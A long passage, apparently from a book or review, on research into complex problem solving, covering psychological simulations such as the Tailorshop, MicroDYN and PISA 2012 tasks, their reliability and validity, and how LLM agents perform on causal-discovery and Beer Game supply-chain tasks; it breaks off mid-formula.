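A narrow range of intelligence shrinks the correlation further. If the students' IQs have a standard deviation of 9 points instead of the usual 15, the 0.42 falls to about 0.27 and the 0.21 to about 0.13. The range in Funke's own sample was narrow. He tested 105 first-year psychology students and invited the top and bottom quarters to run the Tailorshop. By the test's norms, even the bottom quarter scored at about the 75th percentile on average.

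The Lohhausen researchers had some reason to trust their measure of success, because five experimenters and a group of lay people judged the results separately and largely agreed. But this agreement shows only that different judges rated the same run similarly. Each mayor governed once, so nobody knows whether the best mayors would have done well a second time.

### Diagrams and letter names

If intelligence tests fail to predict performance because they don't require people to look for information, as Dörner's explanation holds, they should predict it better when participants are given the information. Funke's explanation doesn't lead to this prediction.

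In 1981, Putz-Osterloh and Lüer had 70 students run the Tailorshop for 15 simulated months. One group received a diagram of the links between the variables, while the other learned only which decisions it could make. According to Funke, the students with the diagram did better, and the more intelligent students in that group outperformed the less intelligent. In the group without the diagram, the correlation between intelligence and performance was zero.

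The evidence is weaker than it looks because the correlation in the diagram group was small, and a significant correlation in one group doesn't necessarily differ significantly from a zero correlation in the other. If each group had 35 students, one correlation would have to reach about 0.45 to differ significantly from a zero correlation in the other group. The study also used the traditional score.

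Funke included the same comparison in his experiment with the top and bottom quarters, giving the diagram to half of the 48 students. He found no sign that the diagram made intelligence matter more, but he had only about an even chance of detecting a moderate effect. On his new score, the more intelligent students averaged 3.96 good months out of twelve and the others 2.25. This difference was significant at the lenient threshold of 0.10 he had set in advance (p = 0.054). On the traditional score, the same runs showed no significant difference (p = 0.33).

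The relationship was modest even with the better score, at 0.28. Funke's colleague A. O. Jäger wrote to him that this was not exactly "berauschend" (thrilling). Comparing only the top and bottom quarters also makes a relationship look stronger than it would among all 105 students. But a wider range of people might have shown a stronger one.

Funke's result doesn't fully refute Dörner either, because Funke changed the task as well as the score. His program displayed demand and the workers' satisfaction, which the original kept hidden, and asked about each possible decision in turn. So even the students without a diagram had less to find out, and Funke conceded that this made the task more like an intelligence test.

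In 1982 Hesse gave 120 students the same equations, worded either as a meaningful scenario or with letters in place of the variables' names. Intelligence predicted success with the letters but not with the scenario. With letters, people have to work out the links from the numbers, because they can't draw on what they already believe, rightly or wrongly, about things like cattle and pasture. This fits Beckmann's finding that people learned less about a system when it was presented as a cherry tree than when it was presented as an abstract machine with the same equations.

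In a later experiment, Putz-Osterloh (1993) gave one group a diagram of a different system. This group steered the system no better than a group without the diagram, but it did better when both groups moved on to a modified version. If she had stopped after the first task, she would have concluded that the diagram was useless.

### Measuring the same person twice

People learn from their first run, which makes it hard to measure reliability by having them repeat it. If some learn more than others, their ranking can change even when chance affects neither score. Funke's 1995 review lists several studies that found low stability. Some researchers concluded that performance in complex situations depends so much on the situation that they shouldn't look for stable scores. Funke replied that researchers who want replicable findings need better experiments.

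Strohschneider reported in 1986 that measures of how people behaved in Moro were more stable than measures of outcomes for the region. This is plausible for a system with a tipping point, like the pasture described earlier, which a slightly too large herd eventually ate bare. An adviser with the same habits in both runs could pass the tipping point in one but not the other. However, stable habits aren't necessarily useful, so measures of behaviour can't simply replace measures of results.

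The Berlin researchers whose data Süß and Kretzschmar report gave 137 school students two shirt factories to run, with different starting positions and economic conditions so that the second run would not simply repeat the first. The results of the two runs correlated at 0.67. By the standard formula for combining measurements, the two together have a reliability of about 0.80, so a second run improves reliability for little extra effort. Results a year apart correlated at only 0.49, compared with 0.90 for the students' scores on a reasoning test.

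*Measuring Performance in Dynamic Decision Making* (Danner, Hagemann and colleagues, 2011) reports a much higher reliability, 0.96, for 158 employees from companies around Heidelberg. The score was the number of months, leaving out the first, in which the value of the firm a participant ran went up. The 0.96 therefore describes how consistent the months of a single run are with each other. A participant who finds a good shirt price in month 3 will probably keep it, and a firm with enough machines in month 6 still has them in month 7. The months can agree closely for these reasons, without showing that the same person would succeed with another firm, or with the same one next year.

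| Comparison | Participants | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Same workshop two weeks apart, months in which cash rose (Funke) | 14 | 0.20 |
| Same workshop two weeks apart, months in which total worth rose (Funke) | 14 | 0.80 |
| Two different workshops (Süß and Kretzschmar) | 137 | 0.67 |
| Workshop runs a year apart (Süß and Kretzschmar) | 137 | 0.49 |
| Months within one run (Danner and colleagues) | 158 | 0.96 |

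Danner and colleagues also compared their count of good months with the total change in the firm's value. The two scores came from the same runs but correlated at only 0.13, partly because seven participants had months with extreme gains or losses. After the researchers trimmed these extremes, the correlation between intelligence and the change in value rose from 0.19 to 0.38.

An examiner can give an LLM agent a second run with no record of the first, so the agent can't carry over what it learned. But reliability also depends on how much the agents being compared differ from one another. Suppose each agent's results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the agents' true levels have a standard deviation of 20, the reliability of a single run is 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8. If they have a standard deviation of 5, it is 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2, although every agent is just as consistent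 as before. Somebody deciding whether to trust a particular agent needs to know how much its results vary between runs, which a reliability coefficient doesn't measure.

### Intelligence, knowledge and a possible separate ability

Early studies disagreed about how intelligence relates to steering performance. Kluwe, Misiak and Haider reviewed them in 1991 and found correlations ranging from −0.52 to 0.46. Better measurement has since reduced this disagreement.

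A year before the two-factory study, the Berlin students had run the Tailorshop. Neither the firm's final worth nor the number of profitable months correlated with any of the intelligence scales. Süß, Oberauer and Kersting noticed that participants pursued two conflicting goals, selling more shirts and improving the profit on each one. Every participant sold at a loss. A participant who went from selling 300 shirts at a loss of 10 each to 400 at a loss of 9 had improved on both goals, but the total loss rose from 3,000 to 3,600.

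When the researchers instead scored the improvements in sales and in profit per shirt, the score correlated with reasoning. This alone isn't strong evidence, because trying a new score after the usual ones have failed gives researchers another chance to find a correlation. But they then modified the workshop and tested the same students again with the two factories. This time the firms' ordinary final worth correlated with reasoning at 0.34.

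Süß and Kretzschmar report that a 2015 meta-analysis by Stadler and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.43 between general intelligence and steering performance, with a margin of error from 0.37 to 0.49. For reasoning, the correlation was 0.47. The average correlation with general intelligence was lower for realistic scenarios (0.34) than for very small artificial systems (0.58). Some researchers introduced these small systems partly because large scenarios gave unreliable scores. Reliability probably explains some of the gap, but prior knowledge also matters more in the realistic scenarios.

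| Study | Task and participants | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Funke | Tailorshop, 48 students from the top and bottom quarters | 0.11 with the traditional score, 0.28 with the new one |
| Süß and Kretzschmar | Tailorshop, 137 school students | 0.22 for general intelligence, 0.34 for reasoning |
| Danner and colleagues | Tailorshop, 158 employees | 0.31 for the number of good months |
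| Süß and Kretzschmar | FSYS, a simulated forestry company, 152 university students | 0.33 for general intelligence, 0.34 for reasoning |

So Dörner's early claim that intelligence is irrelevant was wrong. But a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12 percent of the differences between people, so other influences may matter a great deal.

Before the Berlin students ran their two factories, they answered questions about how the workshop functioned and what a manager should do in it. Their scores on these questions correlated with success at 0.51, more strongly than reasoning did. Once the researchers accounted for this knowledge and for general knowledge of economics, reasoning had no clear effect of its own. Students who reasoned well apparently did better mainly because they had learned more about the workshop before they took charge.

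FSYS reduces the advantage of prior knowledge by using invented names for trees, pests and fertilisers. Knowing about real forests hardly helped students (0.16, which could be due to chance). FSYS is therefore a better test of how well somebody copes with an unfamiliar system than the Tailorshop, where business knowledge helps.

Prior knowledge may also explain why men scored higher than women in the Tailorshop. In the study by Danner and colleagues, men's firms gained value in an average of 3.6 of the eleven counted months and women's in 2.3, although the two groups did about equally well on the intelligence test. The Berlin boys also did better in the Tailorshop than the girls, and they knew more about economics. In FSYS there was no clear difference. Other researchers suggest that women take fewer risks in the Tailorshop and so learn less about it. Under either explanation, the Tailorshop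 score reflects something more specific than a general ability to handle complex systems.

If such a general ability exists, people who do well in one simulation should also do well in others. Werner Wittmann and Süß gave university students three simulations: a power plant, Learn! and the Tailorshop. The correlations between scores on each pair ranged from 0.22 to 0.38. If every simulation had a reliability of 0.67, the figure for a single run of the Tailorshop in Berlin, the correlations without measurement error would be between about 0.33 and 0.57. Even at 0.57, two simulations would share only about a third of the variance in their scores.

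General intelligence, reasoning and creativity also accounted for nearly everything that scores on the three simulations had in common. Süß and Kretzschmar conclude that there is no good evidence for a separate ability. Strohschneider similarly found that intelligence correlated with performance both in Moro and in an abstract system called VEKTOR, but performance in one did not correlate significantly with performance in the other.

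Danner and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. Their participants also controlled a simulated spaceship, and success with the spaceship correlated at 0.31 with success in the Tailorshop. When the researchers held intelligence constant, the correlation fell to 0.20. But their intelligence test used only abstract figures, so the remaining correlation may reflect kinds of reasoning the test doesn't measure, such as reasoning with numbers, which was the best predictor of success among the Berlin students.

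### Aid workers in Dagu

Researchers can test validity more directly by giving a simulation to people who do the real work. In 1981 Reither had 12 experienced aid workers and 12 new ones govern Dagu, the simulated region in a developing country. The experienced workers had worked abroad for about ten years according to one of Funke's accounts, or six to eight according to another, while the new ones had just begun their first assignment.

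The experienced aid workers used a wider range of measures and were more ready to make decisions from the start. But they relied on standard strategies and didn't adapt them when conditions changed, which Reither called the "blindness of the specialists". After 20 simulated years, famine had drastically reduced the population under both groups.

Funke's two possible explanations are that the experts had learned nothing useful in all those years or that the simulation didn't measure their skill. A third possibility, which also came up with Tanaland, is that Dagu was too hard to show who was better. To check this, the researchers would need at least one policy that kept the population fed using only the information the participants had.

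The study was also very small. Participants worked in groups of three, so Reither was comparing only four groups with four others. He could have missed even a substantial advantage for the experienced groups.

Experience seemed more useful in Moro. In 1992 Harald Schaub and Strohschneider reported that managers explored the region more thoroughly than students, intervened more cautiously and got better results on average. But the managers were 25 years older, so their management experience may not be what helped them. If it was, running a company prepared them better for Moro than years of aid work prepared Reither's experts for Dagu, which would be odd if both simulations modelled aid work well.

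### Training on five simulations

Dörner proposed in 1989 that people could become better at complex problems in general by practising on many different ones. Someone who has installed software on several operating systems, for instance, may not know the commands for a new one, but has learned to check the help pages first.

Kretzschmar and Süß tested this idea in *A study on the training of complex problem solving competence*, with the 110 university students mentioned earlier. They randomly assigned the students to training or no training. Over a week, the training group completed ten sessions at home, on a system of abstract colour controls, a publishing house, a power plant, the Tailorshop and a firefighting simulation. The sessions took an average of about six and a half hours in total. Both groups then managed the forests of FSYS for 50 simulated months and answered 11 questions about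 how the system worked. Most of the 152 FSYS participants in the intelligence study also took part in this one, so the two studies aren't independent evidence.

| | Trained | Untrained | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about FSYS, out of 11 | 5.91 | 4.89 | 0.55 |
| Success in controlling FSYS, out of 100 | 58.4 | 57.1 | 0.05 |

The training group was also half a standard deviation better at reasoning before the experiment began, even though students were assigned to groups at random. Adjusting for this difference didn't change the findings. Another 49 students had dropped out, and those who stayed had performed better on some of the cognitive tests, so the results may not apply to less able students.

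The study doesn't rule out that knowledge about a system helps people control it. Knowledge and control correlated at 0.53. If this was because knowledge improves control, an improvement of 0.55 standard deviations in knowledge should have improved control by about 0.29 standard deviations. A study of this size would detect a benefit that large a little less than half the time. The results are compatible with anything from slight harm to a benefit of about 0.4 standard deviations.

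Kretzschmar and Süß suggest that knowing what to do may depend more on the particular system than knowing how to explore it does. They had encouraged the students to explore thoroughly during training, so the students may have practised exploring more than controlling the systems. Nobody knows how stable FSYS results are when people repeat the task, and an unreliable score would make any benefit of training harder to detect.

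People do transfer what they learn between tasks that are much alike. In a 2005 study by Jensen, participants who had practised with a simulation of rabbits and foxes could apply what they learned to a simulation of reindeer and lichen. In both, one population lives off another, so participants may have learned that particular structure rather than a general skill. An agent that has practised on a dozen simulated water supplies may likewise be well prepared for another water supply but no better prepared for a budget crisis.

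### Predicting real work

The Heidelberg study is one of the few to compare simulation scores with performance in actual jobs. Danner and colleagues had supervisors rate the employees on five questions, such as whether they achieved agreed objectives. The number of good months in the Tailorshop correlated with these ratings at 0.19, or 0.22 with intelligence held constant. It did not predict income (0.08). The total change in the simulated firm's value did not significantly predict the ratings or income.

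A correlation of 0.19 is of little use for judging an individual. If an employer picked everyone who scored in the top half on the Tailorshop, about 56 percent would also be in the top half of the supervisors' ratings, compared with 50 percent if the employer picked at random. Danner and colleagues nevertheless consider the score suitable for assessing individuals and suggest that such tasks could complement other methods of selecting job applicants. That seems too optimistic, particularly since men also score higher for reasons that may have nothing to do with the job.

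The supervisors' ratings may be a poor measure of how well people worked. Intelligence had practically no correlation with them (−0.03), although other research has found that it predicts job performance. The participants also came from many occupations, and 40 percent were service workers or sales staff. Each supervisor judged people doing a particular job, so the same rating could mean different things for a shop assistant and an accountant.

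Martin Kersting found a similarly small contribution in a study that followed police officers' job performance over 20 months. The officers completed two simulations, including the Tailorshop, took short intelligence tests, and answered questions about what they had learned from the simulations. Intelligence alone explained 7.3 percent of the differences in job performance, simulation results alone another 3.9 percent, and knowledge of the simulated systems alone another 3.0 percent. The simulations thus improved on the prediction from the intelligence tests, though these short tests were less reliable than full-length ones would have been.

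FSYS has some support too. Dietrich Wagener and Wittmann reported in 2002 that it improved on general intelligence in predicting performance on case studies and in-basket exercises, in which a candidate works through a pile of letters and memos. These exercises imitate office work, so the result is better evidence that one simulation predicts another than that FSYS predicts success in a job. Another study found that adding FSYS to school grades and a short intelligence test improved the prediction of university grades, but the sample was small.

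None of this research tested whether people who govern a simulated town well also govern real towns well. The coefficients describe differences between people, and they may not hold for LLM agents. A person who runs the Tailorshop well may also be patient or good with numbers, and those traits may help at work. An agent could get the same score because its training text included the program's equations. To find out whether agents' scores predict anything, researchers would have to give a range of agents the simulation and the same real task, and see whether those with higher scores also did the task better.

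## Small standardised systems and the dispute over what they test

A session with the Tailorshop takes about an hour and produces one score, because its twelve months depend too much on each other to count as separate measurements. From about 2008, a group around Funke and the psychologist Samuel Greiff replaced the long scenario with a series of short ones. *Interactive Problem Solving within PISA 2012* (Funke, 2011) gives the reasons: each system takes five minutes, and test makers can build many independent systems and score different parts of the ability separately.

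Adding systems makes the total more reliable because chance errors partly cancel out. If one system alone has a reliability of r, then k of them together have:

reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Schoppek and Fischer (2017), in *Common Process Demands of Two Complex Dynamic Control Tasks*, report a reliability of 0.70 for six short systems, which implies only about 0.28 for each. Twelve systems would fit into an hour and have a combined reliability of about 0.82. These figures measure consistency within one sitting, as does the 0.96 for the months of a single Tailorshop run.

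A short system also has a known correct answer, because the examiner wrote the equations. The examiner therefore knows which links exist and can calculate whether a target can be reached. Nobody could do this for Lohhausen. Short systems also make studies easier to compare, since test makers had previously built their tasks unsystematically. Greiff, Wüstenberg and Funke (2012) set out to solve that problem in *Dynamic Problem Solving*.

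The group called its tasks minimal complex systems. As Dörner and Funke explain, complexity has no upper limit but may have a lower one. Someone could start with two variables and one link and keep adding more until the system counts as complex, but nobody has clearly identified that point. The name later changed to "multiple complex systems", which emphasises the number of systems rather than their small size.

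### How MicroDYN works

The best known of these tests is MicroDYN, which Greiff and Funke (2008) presented as a new computer-based assessment. Each system usually has three inputs, three outputs and a cover story, such as fertilisers that affect the taste and size of pumpkins. In Schoppek and Fischer's version, participants have three minutes to change the inputs, watch the outputs and draw arrows for the links they find. They then have 90 seconds and at most four rounds to bring the outputs to given targets.

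A smaller system with invented numbers shows what participants have to work out:

Y(t+1) = Y(t) + 2·A(t)

Z(t+1) = 0.5·Z(t) + 3·A(t) + 4·B(t)

The participant sets A and B and sees Y and Z, but not the equations. Y starts at 10 and Z at 80.

| Round | A | B | New Y | New Z | What the participant can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 | Y stays the same, and Z falls by itself |
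| 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | Z halves each round and doesn't lose a fixed 40 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 40 | Each unit of A adds 2 to Y. Z would have fallen to 10, so each unit of A adds 3 to Z |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | B does nothing to Y. Z would have fallen to 20, so each unit of B adds 4 to Z |

In rounds 3 and 4 the participant changes only one input at a time, a strategy researchers call VOTAT ("vary one thing at a time"). If both inputs had been at 10 in round 3, Z would have risen to 80, and the participant could not have told how much of the rise came from A and how much from B.

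The two rounds without input matter just as much. A participant who skipped them and began with A at 10 would see Z fall from 80 to 70 and conclude that A lowers Z. One who began with B at 10 would see Z stay at 80 and conclude that B has no effect. In *The role of learning in complex problem solving using MicroDYN*, Herrmann, Beckmann and Kretzschmar (2023) therefore argue that varying one thing at a time works only after a round with every input at zero.

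Suppose the targets are 50 for Y and 100 for Z. Y stands at 30 and only A can raise it, so A must be 10. Z will fall from 60 to 30 by itself and gain 30 from A. That leaves it 40 short, so B must also be 10. To hold both outputs at these targets, the participant sets A to 0 and B to 12.5.

### What the scores measure

Herrmann and colleagues gave ten MicroDYN systems to 241 people, nearly all university students. Every second system included autonomous change. On average, 81 percent of participants found exactly the right links in the systems without autonomous change, compared with 44 percent in the systems with it. The number of links can't explain the difference, because inputs had fewer effects on average in the systems with autonomous change. Nearly everyone varied a single input at some point, but considerably fewer began with an empty round. For students like these, a MicroDYN test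 without autonomous change would be too easy to distinguish well between stronger and weaker solvers.

MicroDYN scores knowledge and control separately, although the two correlate so highly that researchers often combine them. The program displays the correct diagram before the control phase so that a failed exploration doesn't lower the control score, but this also lets people control the system well without having learned anything about it. Herrmann and colleagues add that participants can get close to a target without any knowledge, by repeating whatever brought the outputs closer and reversing whatever didn't. A good control score is therefore weak evidence that someone understands the system.

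The most prominent claim for MicroDYN was that adding it to a reasoning test improves predictions of school grades. According to Schoppek and Fischer, studies typically found that MicroDYN explained 5 percent of the differences in grades beyond what was explained by tests of figural reasoning, which use patterns of shapes. But two studies from 2016, by Kretzschmar and colleagues and by Lotz and colleagues, used broader intelligence tests and could not replicate this. The original advantage probably came from comparing MicroDYN with too narrow a test.

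Kretzschmar's group found that scores on MicroDYN and a related test, MicroFIN, were correlated beyond what intelligence could explain. The remaining correlation could reflect a separate ability, or it could reflect skill with this kind of test, since participants take both in much the same way.

### The interactive tasks in PISA 2012

Small systems reached far more people through PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds. The OECD's *PISA 2012 Results* (2014) describes a computer-based problem-solving test that about 85,000 students took in 44 countries and economies. Static tasks gave students all the information from the start, while interactive tasks required them to find some of it themselves, for example by working out how to buy the best ticket from an unfamiliar vending machine.

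Test makers planned two kinds of interactive system, one based on linear equations, as in MicroDYN, and the other on finite state automata. A finite state automaton is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves to another when somebody presses a button. Ticket machines, simple mobile phones and MP3 players work this way.

Across OECD countries, students answered an average of 43.8 percent of the interactive items correctly and 47.1 percent of the static ones. This gap does not show how much harder it is to explore than to reason from given facts, because the two sets of items may have differed in other ways. Comparisons between countries are more useful. In the United States the gap was only 0.7 percentage points. The OECD took this to suggest that American students are open to novelty, tolerate uncertainty and dare to use their intuition. But the percentages don't measure these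 attitudes, and American students may have been more familiar with devices like those in the interactive items.

### The objection that the systems aren't complex

Funke helped develop MicroDYN, but he and Dörner argue that tests like it do not measure complex problem solving. They object that the systems are completely predictable and stable, that participants can master them with a single strategy, and that they have too little content for knowledge of the world to matter. They repeat Funke's earlier warning that "Minimal complex systems run the danger of becoming minimal valid systems." They would prefer the label "dynamic problem solving", and they criticise a company for selling such a test to businesses as a measure of complex problem solving.

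Funke (2014), in *Analysis of minimal complex systems and complex problem solving require different forms*, explains that someone steering a small system finds its causes by experiment, and the instructions sometimes warn against relying on prior knowledge. The Tailorshop has too many variables to work out by experiment, so participants have to use what they already believe, for instance that a "Machine 100" makes twice as many shirts as a "Machine 50". Governments are in the same position, since they can't change one feature of the school system at a time until they find the best combination.

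Good evidence supports the objection about a single strategy. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people taking MicroDYN may mostly be learning how to explore, and that they learn this early in the test. After that, each system mainly tests whether they apply the same strategy. The strategy isn't obvious, though, or more students would have succeeded in the systems that change on their own.

Dörner and Funke's claim that linear systems are simple is less convincing. They reason that such systems are easy to understand because more input leads to more output. But many people failed at the sugar factory, which follows a linear equation, and at finding when the department store was fullest, which requires only addition. MicroDYN is probably easy for other reasons: participants can see every output, their experiments do no harm, and each system lasts only a few rounds.

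Defenders of small systems reply that MicroDYN can include autonomous change, which Herrmann and colleagues regard as an essential difference between complex and conventional problems. MicroDYN also lets examiners set the number of links in advance, so they need not infer a system's complexity from how many people fail. Dörner and Funke themselves accept that reducing complexity to a minimum is appropriate for psychometric purposes, but they object to using the results to understand how people cope with overload and uncertainty.

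Greiff and others defended small systems in a 2015 comparison of several tests. According to Schoppek and Fischer, it found that MicroDYN shared 24 percent of its variance with MicroFIN after accounting for figural reasoning, but only 7 percent with the Tailorshop. Critics replied that the researchers had given participants just one round of the Tailorshop and no separate time to explore it. The low figure may reflect poor measurement of Tailorshop performance, and it doesn't show which test is better.

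### Does practice with MicroDYN help with a harder system?

Schoppek and Fischer tested this with Dynamis2, a program that also uses linear equations but runs in real time. In one of its systems, the participant gives three medicines to control the levels of three invented substances in the blood. The levels change every second whether or not the participant acts, and a run lasts 250 seconds. The researchers randomly assigned 165 people to four groups. Each group practised one of the two programs, then used either the same program or the other one two days later.

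| Practice beforehand | Average Dynamis2 score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| None | −0.21 |
| MicroDYN | −0.03 |
| Dynamis2 | 0.24 |

Practising Dynamis2 raised Dynamis2 scores by 0.45 points, and practising MicroDYN raised them by 0.18 points, or 40 percent as much. That percentage is imprecise, and the 0.18-point gain is statistically significant only because the researchers had predicted that practice would help. Without that prediction, p would be about 0.07. They found no benefit from Dynamis2 practice on MicroDYN, where people who had practised Dynamis2 scored 6.75 out of 12, compared with 6.90 for people with no practice. Schoppek and Fischer had expected little or no transfer in this direction, because Dynamis2 demands so much attention that people have little left for learning general lessons.

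The researchers had also expected varying one thing at a time to explain the benefit, but the data did not clearly support this. The benefit seemed to come instead from setting all the inputs back to zero and waiting to see what the system did by itself. People who had practised MicroDYN did this 5.2 times on average while exploring Dynamis2, compared with 1.9 times for those who had not. It also correlated more strongly with success (0.40) than varying one input did (0.28). The researchers found this only after looking at the data, so a new experiment needs to confirm it. The explanation is plausible, however, because every Dynamis2 system in the study changed by itself.

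Individual scores on the two programs correlated at 0.47, or 0.42 with figural reasoning held constant. MicroDYN therefore predicts performance in a faster and harder system of the same type, though that system is still very different from a simulated town. Schoppek and Fischer acknowledge that the two programs are similar and warn against generalising to complex problem solving as a whole.

### Precision against resemblance

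An examiner can collect a participant's answers on about twelve small systems in the time one run of the Tailorshop takes, and mark each against known equations. But these systems leave out much of what went wrong in Moro. The herd there prospered for years before the wells ran dry, and no participant can experience such a delay in four rounds. MicroDYN also can't test whether somebody would have asked about the groundwater, because it displays every output on the screen. Its targets are numbers, whereas participants acting as mayor of Lohhausen had to decide for themselves what prosperity meant.

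An examiner can reduce this conflict by using both kinds of task. If an adviser ruins Moro but easily identifies small systems, it probably doesn't have a general inability to work out causes. The examiner can then look for another explanation, such as that the adviser didn't ask for information or reacted too late.

### What a high score would show about an LLM agent

For an agent that can write code, MicroDYN may be little more than an exercise in algebra. Each equation in the worked example has at most four weights, for A, B, Y and Z, and a short program can calculate them all from the four rounds in the table. The agent wouldn't need to vary one input at a time, because almost any four sufficiently different rounds would do. It would need to recognise that the system is linear, which it may have learned from published descriptions of the test. People have limited working memory and three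 minutes, so the same score would reflect different abilities in a student and an agent.

*Agentic Exploration of Physics Models* (2025) shows that agents can work this way. An LLM agent investigated unknown physical systems by choosing the starting conditions for its own experiments and fitting equations to the results, using a form of linear regression where that method was suitable. Its equations often matched the real system almost perfectly, but it found the right equations only some of the time for more complex or unusual systems.

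No published study seems to have tested a language model on MicroDYN itself. The closest equivalent is *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which LLM agents study a crystal whose properties influence one another through hidden equations, most of them linear. The agent receives earlier measurements, can change the crystal's properties a limited number of times, and must then predict the frequency of a second crystal that follows the same equations. It must also state which links between properties it believes exist. The researchers generated new equations for each task, so no model could have memorised them.

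In tasks with six variables, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting predicted the frequency correctly 92 percent of the time when it had only the earlier measurements. But it scored 0.47 for the links, on a scale where 1 means finding every real link and inventing none. When it could also run experiments, it predicted the frequency correctly in 80 percent of tasks, and its score for the links rose to 0.80. The low score without experiments may not be a failure of reasoning, because measurements alone often can't show which of two variables affects the other. But it shows that an agent can predict a result accurately while being wrong about much of the system behind it.

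The agents also tended to stop experimenting too soon. In tasks with four or five variables, they left about half of their permitted experiments unused, and the runs that failed usually ended with equations that contradicted the agent's own data. The smaller GPT-5-mini solved 24 of 50 four-variable tasks, and 30 when it had to check its equations against its data before answering, though this difference could be chance. Newer models would probably do better, but an examiner should still record whether an agent checks its conclusions, just as Dörner and Güss watched for managers who never checked the effect of a measure.

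Researchers can now generate such tasks automatically. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a method that turns mathematical models into decision tasks lasting several periods. The method can either hide parts of a problem, so that the agent has to discover them, or write out the whole problem in advance. An agent that does well only with the written version has trouble finding out how the system works. If it does badly with both, it can't steer well even when it knows the equations.

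In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), some people chose their own experiments to find out what activates a machine, while others only watched the experiments of a person they were paired with. Both members of a pair saw the same evidence, so any difference in what they learned must have come from something other than the data. An examiner could pair LLM agents in the same way to find out whether an agent gains anything from choosing its own experiments.

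A low MicroDYN score would be a good reason not to give an agent a harder system to run. A high score would show that the agent can work out how a small system works if it can experiment without doing harm, but not that it would stop experimenting at the right time. Setting every input to zero for a round is harmless in MicroDYN, but in a town it could mean a month without wages, repairs or water treatment.

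## LLM agents on delay and inventory tasks

An agent that can work out a small system by experiment may still handle delays badly, because a poor decision can look harmless for weeks. The Beer Game tests this with simple rules. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, had LLM agents play all four roles, from retailer to factory. Each week an agent sees its stock and backlog, the latest order from its customer, and its own last order and delivery, then decides how many cases to order. Deliveries arrive two weeks after the supplier ships them, and customer demand rises once, as in Sterman's games.

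### Average costs against student teams

Long and colleagues ran each setup 30 times and compared the results with those of 12 groups of Georgia Tech students, more than 100 people in all, who had played the same game. The comparison covers 20 weeks because some groups played only that long.

| Players | Average cost in dollars | Compared with the students |
|---|---|---|
| Students (11 groups) | 3,207 | |
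| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 121 percent higher |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 33 percent lower |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 35 percent lower |
| Qwen-3 4B | 728 | 77 percent lower |
| Qwen-3 4B, told customer demand and given a budget limit | 652 | 80 percent lower |

GPT-5 mini's saving overstates how well it played, because a few student groups with very high costs raised the human average. Seven of the 11 groups spent less than GPT-5 mini did on average, and the median group spent only $1,735. The researchers also left out a twelfth group, which ran up costs of $208,920. Including it would have raised the students' average above $20,000 and GPT-5 mini's apparent saving to almost 90 percent. GPT-5 mini avoided the worst human results, but it didn't play better than a typical group. Qwen-3 4B did, since only one student group had lower costs than its average.

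The choice of model mattered more than anything else the researchers varied. Costs were 70 percent lower with GPT-5 mini than with GPT-4o mini. Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 broke the ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Long and colleagues attribute the newer models' better results to their ability to reason step by step. That explanation is uncertain for the best model, because the main text calls it Qwen-3 4B but the appendix labels its results "Qwen2.5 3B Instruct", an older model not trained to reason this way.

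### How much the same agent varies

A model with a low average can still do badly on its next run. Long and colleagues studied this spread between runs in a longer, 25-week game, again running each model 30 times.

| Agent | Average cost | Standard deviation | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 1,772 | 8,644 | 45 percent |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 2,103 | 8,912 | 52 percent |
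| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 406 | 2,847 | 26 percent |

The paper's text gives the range in the last column as 26 to 45 percent, but its table lists 52 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, which follows from that model's other figures.

The game was identical in each of these runs, including the customers, starting stock and instructions, yet the worst GPT-5 mini run cost more than twice the average. Student results varied even more, with costs ranging from $1,583 to $14,755 across the six groups that finished the longer game and were not excluded by the researchers. But those were different groups, and each played once. A firm can keep a human team that does well, but it can learn little from one good GPT-5 mini run about how the same agent will do next time.

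A model can also perform consistently but badly. Over 20 weeks, GPT-4o mini's costs varied by only 13 percent of their average, the least of any model in the study, but they were more than twice the students' costs.

### Agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip effect occurs within a single run. Long and colleagues describe a related effect across runs, which they call agent bullwhip. They take the orders that one stage placed in one particular week of every run, and measure how far these orders differ:

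σ²(k,t) = variance, across runs, of the order that stage k places in week t

Ψ(k,t) = σ²(k,t) / σ²(k−1,t)

Stage k−1 is the next one towards the customer. If Ψ is greater than 1, the differences between runs grow as orders move up the supply chain. Suppose that in week 15 of four runs, the retailer orders 8, 8, 9 and 7 cases, and the wholesaler orders 6, 8, 12 and 6. The variances are 0.5 and 6, so Ψ is 12. Agent bullwhip can also develop over time, when a single stage's orders differ more between runs in week 16 than in week 15. In the 30 runs with Qwen-3 4B, the differences grew both up the supply chain and over time.

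Customers could cause some of this variation in a real supply chain, so the researchers divide the variance of an order q into two parts. D stands for the whole sequence of customer demand:

Var(q) = Var(average of q for a given D) + Average(variance of q for a given D)

Part of the variance in orders comes from demand and the rest from the agents' own decisions. Suppose demand is equally likely to be calm or to surge, and an agent orders 8 cases on average when demand is calm and 12 when it surges. The demand-driven variance is then 4. If the agent's orders also vary between runs, with a variance of 9 when demand is calm and 25 when it surges, the decision-driven variance is the average of those, 17. Better information about customers could remove at most the demand-driven variance of 4.

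Long and colleagues isolated the variation caused by the agents' decisions by having customers order exactly four cases every week. Orders still differed between runs, a little at the retailer and much more further up the chain. Student teams may overreact to a rise in demand, but here demand was constant and the agents caused all of the variation themselves.

A simplified model shows why small inconsistencies grow. Each stage forecasts demand, aims to have θ weeks' worth of it in stock or on order, and misses that target by a random amount with variance σ². The forecast moves a fraction λ of the way towards each new order. From one stage to the next, the variance grows by at least

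Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

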